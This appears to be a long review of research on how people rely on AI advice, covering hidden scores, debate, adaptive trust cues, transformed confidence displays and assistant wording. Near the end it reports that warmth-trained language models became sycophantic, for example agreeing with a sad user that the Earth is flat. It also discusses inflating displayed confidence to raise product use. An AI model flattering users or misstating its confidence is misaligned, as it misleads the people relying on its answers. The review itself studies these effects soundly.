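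Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for every condition. For the other group, the system hid all the wrong scores and a few right ones, and showed a message saying the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions whose scores the system would hide.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
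|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message in place of the score | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to their normal level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong advice. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. The scores still shown may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only 2 percentage points more needed treatments than without AI, compared with 13 for the rest, so familiarity might help. But the experienced group also included more physicians. And because clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, tiredness could explain part of the drop in both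 AI groups.

The experiment used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so only 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses and would hide more correct scores. Hiding a score that was usually wrong raised accuracy by 5 points. If showing a correct score would raise accuracy by 20 points compared with showing none, hiding one correct score would cancel the benefit of hiding four wrong ones.

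Noti and Chen's procedure avoids part of this problem. The person commits to an estimate before learning whether advice will appear, and can't change it if none appears, so the lack of advice can't influence that decision. Answering first always takes extra time, however.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

An AI can also give people evidence to help them decide, without recommending an answer. Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person then picks an option, asks for the evidence for and against it, and can move on to another. A doctor might see that two diseases are plausible and the evidence for each, but not which one the AI rates as more likely.

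Experiments on whether this works have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that people made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each option than when shown either a recommendation or an explanation alone. They relied on the AI less, and under-relied on it slightly more than when they saw a recommendation.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such gain. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The Brier score is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

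| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

None of the differences in score was statistically significant, but the extra time was. With four cases per person, the study could have missed a modest effect on scores. Only 62.6% of the people who had to ask for the evidence opened it in every round, whereas Le and colleagues showed some of it by default. The AI was also only slightly better than unaided people (0.178), so its evidence may have added little.

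Jain and colleagues provide the best case for leaving out the verdict. They gave people different parts of the AI checker's output for the sentences it was unsure about. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong, so people gained nothing overall.

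When raters saw quotations, the routed system reached 91.3% accuracy, two points more than with unaided raters. Practice probably explains some of that gain, because many of the raters who saw quotations could have taken part in the earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided raters had improved enough for the routed system to reach 90.3%. In that round, quotations made no significant difference, and showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy.

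Leaving out the verdict is not best for every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people did best on law school admission questions with explanations written by a language model.

### Critics, opponents and second opinions

A critic looks for flaws in someone else's answer. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, which critiques other models' output. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

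In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on COVID-19 claims with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Three rounds of debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and in 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser.

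Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain from debate on little-known scientific and technological subjects. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but barely changed with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the people in the debates had started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher than the other group's, a difference that could be due to chance with about 100 people in each condition.

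In both experiments the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a debate always includes the right one. Most real advisers are right more often than that. From the figures that Rahman and colleagues give, people finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for it and 37% when it argued against it. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right a share *q* of the time, their accuracy would be

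0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

This exceeds the debate's 70.1% once *q* is above about 0.70. Debate is therefore most attractive when the AI is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is right. But it takes time, about 11 minutes per claim in the COVID-19 sessions. A one-round version is quicker to read, but Jain and colleagues found that it neither helped people nor misled them.

A second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent of the first one's. On some questions in the quiz tournaments, teams agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AIs before making their final choice. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the agreement reassured teams, and they failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was little help, since picking the more confident side in a disagreement did little better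 than chance.

An AI that has seen the user's answer may also no longer give an independent opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant that first asks doctors whether they want to share their own assessment. If they don't, it lists possible diagnoses, with reasons for and against each, before the doctor and the AI compare their assessments. As the title indicates, what the doctor shares can push the AI towards harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones, so a doctor who wants an independent check should ask for the AI's analysis first.

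### Assistants that only ask questions

An assistant that gives no answers cannot lead anyone to accept a wrong answer. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes such an assistant for lessons on climate change. It asks students for evidence, raises objections they have missed and has them compare the options against stated criteria, but it will not decide for them.

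There is little evidence that assistants that ask questions instead of giving advice help people match their trust to the AI's reliability. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, make that claim for a chatbot that asks students about their responses to difficult situations and refuses to advise them. Their pilot had four participants, only one of whom did not have the dialogue, and it measured how much people liked the experience, not whether they relied on the chatbot appropriately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which questions made people better at spotting flawed claims, but those questions were about answers an AI had already given.

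There is slightly better evidence for an assistant that organises what the user has found. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), people uncovered facts about two options one at a time and took notes. On request, a language model summarised the notes and asked what the person still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants decided more accurately and felt more confident with this help, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would be worthwhile. The assistant worked only from the notes, so it could not supply facts the user had not found. Someone who doesn't know whether two drugs interact needs the answer or a source that contains it, which such an assistant can't provide.

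## Fitting the AI's signals to the person using it

Some versions of selective advice take account of how the user is likely to react, and designers can do the same with the signals around the advice. Someone who distrusts an AI may need reasons to take its answer seriously, while someone who accepts everything may need reasons to doubt it, so a fixed display can't serve both. The display can change as the person's trust rises and falls, or a designer can adjust the confidence score in advance to allow for how people interpret it.

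### A loop that compares trust with reliability

Adaptive calibration is a loop with four steps. The system estimates how much the user trusts the AI, estimates how reliable the AI is, compares the two, and acts when the gap passes a threshold. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built such a loop into a chatbot. At each step *t* of a session, *H*ₜ is the estimate of the user's trust and *M*ₜ is the estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between them is

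Δₜ = *H*ₜ − *M*ₜ.

The system classifies the user as over-trusting when Δₜ is above a threshold τ, under-trusting when it is below −τ, and well calibrated in between.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 steps in all. In *H*ₜ, the participant's acceptance or rejection of each response had about 85% of the weight and ratings had the rest, so *H*ₜ is closer to a measure of reliance than of trust. Without the participants' knowledge, a researcher inserted flaws into some responses, had the AI correct or explain others, and scored each of these events to produce *M*ₜ. The table follows one participant without legal training through a legal task, where τ was 0.06.

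| Step | What had happened | *H*ₜ | *M*ₜ | Δₜ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the session | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Under-trust |
| 3 | First inserted flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Under-trust |
| 4 | The participant's trust rose | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Over-trust |
| 5 | Second inserted flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Over-trust |
| 6 | The participant's trust fell | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Over-trust |
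| 8 | The AI corrected a response | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Well calibrated |

The largest gap, at step 5, is partly an artefact of timing. The system lowered *M*ₜ as soon as the researcher recorded a flaw, but updated *H*ₜ only after the participant had seen and rated the response, so even a participant who noticed the flaw at once would have looked over-trusting for a step.

Over-trusting participants saw the fixed warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." Under-trusting participants saw a message that the system generally performed well. These messages had very little effect. On steps with only a message, *H*ₜ stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps and 26 of 38 under-trust steps. It also stayed the same on 19 of 29 well-calibrated steps, when no message appeared.

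When the researcher also prompted the AI to explain or correct something, *H*ₜ changed on 19 of 21 steps, rising on 14 and falling on 5. But the researcher chose when to prompt the AI, and 8 of the 21 prompts came shortly after trust had dropped, when it might have recovered anyway. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the researcher used them, but this was because the scoring rule raised the AI's score, *M*ₜ, after every correction, not because participants became more cautious. Their trust rose on three of those six steps.

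Ding and colleagues built the system to find problems with this kind of design, and they found several. They set the starting value of *M*ₜ at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge test, while participants' starting trust averaged 0.658. Every session therefore began in "under-trust", so the system could encourage people to rely on it before it had any evidence about the task. The gap between the two values exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, which is often enough to cause alarm fatigue. The researchers also set the strictest threshold for legal work because they considered it the riskiest, but legal sessions exceeded their threshold least often because their gaps were smaller.

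The gap between a user's trust and the AI's reliability also doesn't account for how well the user would do alone. If someone trusts the AI too much but would do even worse without it, a warning that leads them to rely on it less can hurt their performance.

### Arguments for people with low trust, doubts for people with high trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a simpler loop on more people. They asked users how much they trusted the AI and intervened when users reported very low or very high trust, without estimating the AI's reliability.

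People with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, answered again, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated, and one version had a well-calibrated confidence score and was right 71% of the time. Another, used only for the science questions, was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Without help, people got 67% of the science questions right and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right, so neither group had much reason to trust the AI blindly.

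Trust strongly predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Those figures compare averages at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. Still, they suggest that a change in trust mainly changes how often people follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

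Before the experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write arguments for and against every possible answer. If a user's trust was below 5, the AI's answer came with a supporting explanation of three or four sentences, and the user had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If trust was above 8, the answer came with a counter-explanation, which still backed the answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. The table shows the range of effects across the three settings, compared with users who saw only the answer and confidence score. It covers only problems where the user began with low or high trust and initially disagreed with the AI.

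| What users saw | Fall in the targeted error | Fall in both error rates added together | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Under-reliance: 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Over-reliance: 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The 38% is a fall in the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, which has a maximum of 200%. Someone who accepts half the wrong advice and rejects half the right advice scores 100%. The figure is also the best result from three settings and applies only when trust was low. Across all the problems where people and the AI disagreed, the effects were mostly smaller.

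Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy. With the well-calibrated AI, they also made people answering science questions reject more correct advice when their trust was low. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at high trust than people who never saw any. Users did better overall, on both science questions and diagnoses, when the researchers combined the two kinds in one session, showing supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust, than when they used either kind alone.

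Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses, but only on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking had no clear benefit. The message was untrue, since the simulated AI did no extra thinking.

In a last experiment, people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The model answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed. The supporting explanation was its reasoning for the majority answer, and the counter-explanation was its reasoning for the other answer, if it had produced any. Each group had 30 people. When their trust was low, people who got explanations rejected 44.4% of the right advice, compared with 65.1% for those who got none.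 When their trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 56.4% for those without explanations.

In all of these comparisons, the explanations affect later trust, so the low-trust moments in the group that saw them may come from different people or problems than those in the group that did not. Adding participants would not fix this. Also, few people contributed enough cases to measure individually. When the researchers calculated an average for each user, most conditions had fewer than ten users with at least three relevant cases.

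The fixed cut-offs of 5 and 8 suit an AI that is about as accurate as its users. If the AI is much more accurate, trust of 9 out of 10 might be reasonable, and counter-explanations could lead people to reject correct answers. Supporting explanations could lead people to accept wrong answers, because they give reasons for the AI's answer even when it is wrong. A company that wanted people to use its product more could build only the supporting explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

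### Estimating trust without asking

Those experiments depended on people reporting their trust after every problem. Reporting it did not seem to change their behaviour. In a separate check, people who reported their trust were right 61.9% of the time after advice, compared with 60.2% for people who did not. But few people would answer the same question dozens of times a day at work, so the researchers tried to estimate trust from what had happened so far. They used 45 sessions to develop their methods and another 30 to test them.

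| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| The AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| A running score of the AI's successes and failures | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| The same score, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
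| A statistical model trained on past sessions | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

F1 combines the share of high-trust moments that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A method that catches half of those moments and is wrong in half of its alarms has an F1 of 0.5, and no method scored higher. With this many errors, many counter-explanations would go to people whose trust was not high.

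Biswas and colleagues found that feedback often leaves people's beliefs unchanged, which helps explain the poor results. So two people who have seen the same successes and failures can trust the AI very differently.

### Predicting what the user will do

A system can predict whether a person will rely on the AI without first estimating their trust. Pred-RC, a method described in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), uses such predictions to decide when to show a cue, which in the paper's experiment was the AI's confidence score. The work was partly a response to an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada, in which people kept relying too much on an AI despite a permanent reliability indicator but relied on it less when an extra signal appeared.

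For each task, Pred-RC predicts how likely the person is to hand it to the AI with the cue and without it, and compares both probabilities with the AI's own chance of success. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, and the predicted chance that the person would use it was 65.7% with the cue and 34.9% without it. Pred-RC showed the cue because it would shrink the gap from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. The system shows a cue only if it would help by a set amount, so it leaves the cue out when the person would probably make the same choice either way.

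The researchers tested this on distorted images of letters and digits, like those that websites use to keep out bots. For each of 60 images, people either typed the characters or let an AI do it. The AI was good at the two styles of image in its training data and poor at two others. To train the prediction model, the researchers had 151 people do the task with cues on a random selection of images. The model used each person's history, including earlier cues, and predicted 81.6% of choices correctly.

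Another 52 people then worked with Pred-RC. When cues appeared at random, people became worse at choosing which images to give the AI as the cues became rarer. With Pred-RC, fewer cues made little difference to their choices, so people could be interrupted less often. This matters most when cues are intrusive, as when a robot has to speak them aloud.

The model's predictions could also be badly wrong. One participant watched the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. Two images later, the model still predicted about a 96% chance that this person would use the AI, with or without a cue. No cue appeared, and the person typed an answer to an image that the AI would have read correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned that people usually gave the AI images with a blue background, and so gave too little weight to what this person had just seen.

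Pred-RC also has a questionable target: it tries to bring the chance that people use the AI close to the AI's chance of success. If an AI is right on 70% of similar tasks and a person on 50%, always using the AI gives 70% right answers, while using it 70% of the time gives 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64%. The researchers acknowledge that the method ignores people's own ability. In their experiment, people correctly typed 84.4% of the images they kept, so they would often have done better to type an image themselves when the AI had a 75% chance of reading it.

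### Changing the score to suit the reader

The Pred-RC experiment used the AI's raw confidence score rather than its estimated chance of success. In a pilot, Fukuchi and Yamada found that people responded better to the raw score, probably because the estimated chances were bunched near 0% and 100%. If people use one number better than another, a designer might deliberately transform the number to suit them.

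Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, suggests one transformation. It holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The usual formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

The parameter γ sets the strength of the distortion, and at γ = 1 there is none. With the classic value of 0.61, people treat a displayed 90% as about 71% and a displayed 10% as about 19%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used 0.71, a value fitted to Americans in an international survey, at which people treat a displayed 90% as about 79%.

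To make people act as if the chance is 90%, a designer would invert the formula and display the probability whose weight is 90%, which is about 97% at γ = 0.71. The formula has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation. It works well near 50% but overshoots at high probabilities, turning a true 90% into nearly 100%.

The researchers tested the prospect-theory correction on two tasks, with 20 cases per person. In one, 150 people saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing a prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Some groups saw a neural network's raw scores, and others saw calibrated scores, with or without the correction. Everyone learned the real outcome after each case, except for one group that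 saw randomly chosen outcomes.

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the scores. When scores were both calibrated and corrected, decisions followed them significantly more closely than in any other group, except the loan group that saw corrected but uncalibrated scores. Trust ratings were about the same for every method except the one with random outcomes, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the effect.

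The researchers did not report whether decisions improved, and a closer match between decisions and scores could mean only that people relied on the scores more. Stretching scores towards 0% and 100% can also strengthen the correlation between them by itself, because people respond more clearly to larger differences. The group with random outcomes saw similar scores and followed them less. This shows that people noticed whether predictions came true, but not that the correction worked by cancelling a bias in how people weigh probabilities. Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, and someone who acts cautiously on a 90% forecast may still believe the chance is 90%.

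### When exaggeration helps and when it hurts

A few years earlier, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did measure accuracy. They used thousands of past responses to model how people react to advice, then searched for the transformation of the confidence score that would lead to the best final answers. One of its two parameters sets how steeply the displayed score rises, and the other sets a minimum. The minimum can change the display a great deal. For illustration, with the slope unchanged and a minimum of 73%, a true score of 60% appears as about 80% and a true score of 90% as about 96%.

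People judged the period of paintings, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic and how much someone earned. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. The search tended to make the advice look more confident than it was, which generally improved people's final answers. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. In a repeat with British participants, the exaggerated scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

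On their own, people got only 64% of the paintings right. Someone that much less accurate than an adviser will usually gain by following it more, so an exaggerated score corrects under-reliance. When the adviser is barely better than the person, exaggeration should do harm, and a later study found that it did. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 126 people an AI that was right on 70% of city photographs, while people alone were right on about 65%. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

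Advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, by 7.2 points when its confidence was too high and by 6.5 points when it was too low. Overconfidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more right advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI correctly identified the mismatch.

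In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice cases. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often than before, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They had also lost trust in the AI's answers, although it was still right 70% of the time. Participants apparently did not distinguish between the AI being bad at estimating its own accuracy and being bad at judging photographs.

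### The objection that the number is no longer true

The main objection to transformed scores is that they mislead anyone who reads them literally. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, then by the abstention rule given earlier, the AI's answer is worth acting on only if its chance of being right is above 19/20, or 95%. Suppose the display turns a true 90% into 97%. A user who weighs probabilities as prospect theory predicts will treat the 97% as 90% and hold back, as they should, but a user who takes it literally will act when they shouldn't. The same error will occur if a colleague reads the score in a file or software uses it in a calculation.

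One defence is that a display should help people decide well, and a true number they misread doesn't do that. This argument has some force when tests on the actual users show better decisions. But Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI in their experiments could mislead people, and they say their methods are not suitable for practical use. They also did not study how people adapt over time. Someone who learns that answers marked 97% are wrong one time in ten may start to discount every score, and in the second experiment by Li and colleagues, people discounted the answers as well.

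If users never find out that the confidence scores were adjusted, the benefit would remain, but a seller could also raise the scores to increase use of a product. Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should require displayed confidence to match accuracy or allow well-meant adjustments.

People's confidence in their own answers can also shift towards the AI's displayed confidence, as it did in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). For most participants, this made self-confidence a worse guide to accuracy, usually because it rose when their accuracy didn't. An inflated score could therefore make people more confident in their own wrong answers as well as the AI's.

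### Adjusting the score to what the user already knows

Another adjustment fits the score to the user while keeping it calibrated. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) observes that a score can be well calibrated on average and still mislead when combined with the user's own view. Suppose answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the user leans toward the AI's answer and 60% when the user leans against it. A user who sees only "80%" has to work out that difference alone.

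The remedy is to calibrate the score separately for different levels of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the display would show 95% or 60%, depending on the user's first answer. Each number is still how often such answers are right, and it is based on more information than the 80% was.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence that it was red, saw an AI's confidence, and could revise. The AI's scores were perfectly calibrated. The researchers changed how well those scores fitted the players' own confidence by controlling which cards players saw.

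They measured the fit by what they call alignment error. If both the player and the AI are more confident of red in one situation than in another, red should be at least as likely in the first. Suppose both put the chance of red at 70% in one kind of round and 60% in another, but red comes up 55% of the time in the first and 65% in the second. The alignment error is the difference, 0.10. The largest error was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group and 0.06 in the best.

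When their first guess was not the best one for the pile, players in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. The researchers then used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the AI's scores for the worst-aligned version, which cut the largest alignment error to 0.12 but raised the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong among players whose first guess was right for the pile and weak among the rest. The researchers expect a larger effect from more data and finer adjustments.

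Better alignment should also make it easier to learn how to use the scores. In theory, the best policy for someone using a well-aligned AI is to trust its predictions more as its confidence rises. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make the best policy quicker to learn.

The method needs each user's confidence in every case and enough past cases with known outcomes to check the AI's accuracy at each level of that confidence. Users also have to state their confidence before they see the AI's score. Otherwise their confidence may drift towards the displayed number, as in *As Confidence Aligns*, and the system would be adjusting its score to an opinion that the score had already changed.

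## How the AI's wording and persona affect reliance

An assistant's wording affects how far people trust it, even without a confidence score. Its answers may sound certain or hesitant, friendly or brisk, personal or detached. Developers set this style by training the model on examples of it, or by writing standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own instructions, which may give the assistant a name and a personality.

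Unlike a confidence score, which can change with each answer, an AI's manner stays much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so by itself it does little to help people tell good advice from bad. It mainly changes how often people follow the AI overall, unless it also changes how much they check or how accurate the model is.

### Persuasive explanations

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how the style of the argument affects people's decisions. Of 320 people recruited online, half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, chose an answer, rated their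 confidence, and learned whether they had been right.

One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation that the researchers had GPT-4o write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty. GPT-4o was right on roughly 68% of the student cases and 74% of the income cases.

The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance, and none held in full.

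| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More persuasive explanations lower accuracy | Not supported: accuracy did not differ significantly between groups |
| More persuasive explanations make people follow the AI more often | Partly supported: explanations increased reliance, but more persuasion did not increase it further |
| Confidence matches accuracy best without persuasion | Not supported: explanations had no clear effect on the match |

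Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone. The persuasive ones came close, but the extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This could explain why accuracy did not improve. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise the share of its right predictions that people follow by 3 percentage points and the share of its wrong ones by 7. The gain is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and the loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so they cancel out.

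People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. About 23% of those who saw either persuasive style did better than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, though this difference could be due to chance.

Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the study counted coincidental agreement as reliance. They also learned the right answer after every case, which may have weakened the effect of the wording. They couldn't question the AI, and a chatbot that replies to objections might be more persuasive.

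Explanations can seem clearer without improving decisions. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that explanations with examples appeared to make an AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. An explanation is more likely to help if people can use it to check the answer.

### Doubt in the first person

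Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an AI's answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 0% of answers that began with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began with "I'm pretty confident it's", although the last two phrases mean almost the same thing.

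Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether it matters whose doubt an AI's answer seems to express. They asked 404 online workers in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

One group saw answers that never expressed doubt. For two other groups, the researchers added doubt to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but"). They chose those answers at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong, and the experiment tested only the effect of sounding hesitant.

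| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer right | Desire to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| General doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. General doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly on either measure, so the study doesn't show that first-person doubt improves decisions more. Only first-person doubt made people less willing to use the AI.

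A random expression of doubt can improve accuracy if it prompts people to check the answer. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. People who had no AI searched for 92.9% of their answers and were the most accurate group.

Expressing doubt also had a drawback when the AI was right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared answers that expressed doubt with answers that didn't in each group.

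| Kind of doubt | People right when the AI was wrong: without doubt / with doubt | People right when the AI was right: without doubt / with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 43.6% / 52.0% | 92.2% / 89.2% |
| General | 32.8% / 48.0% | 94.8% / 83.1% |

If *q* is the share of answers that the AI gets right, a random first-person phrase improves accuracy only when

8.4 × (1 − *q*) > 3.0 × *q*,

which means that *q* must be below about 0.74. The same calculation for general doubt gives about 0.57. These thresholds are rough, but as with forcing steps, the benefit shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate.

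First-person doubt may also have made people more careful with answers that expressed no doubt. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% of people who never saw any doubt. There was no such difference in the general group. When people explained the doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the general group. That could explain the difference, because someone who thinks the AI itself is limited has reason to check all its answers, not just those to questions that seem hard.

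Using "I" did not make the AI seem more human, with ratings close to 3 out of 5 for human-likeness in all three AI groups. But the wording can still affect reliance. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a system called ShapeBot, in which people's reliance depended on whether its answers used "I" or "ShapeBot", and on whether they used "thinks" or "knows". They caution that the first person might make unjustified confidence more convincing, just as it can strengthen a warning.

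### Warmth and accuracy

Those experiments changed the AI's wording but kept its answers equally or almost equally accurate. In practice, training a model to use a different manner can also change its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations with more empathy and reassurance but the same content. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

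The researchers then tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when it stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' example, a warm model sympathizes with a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat, then agrees that it is.

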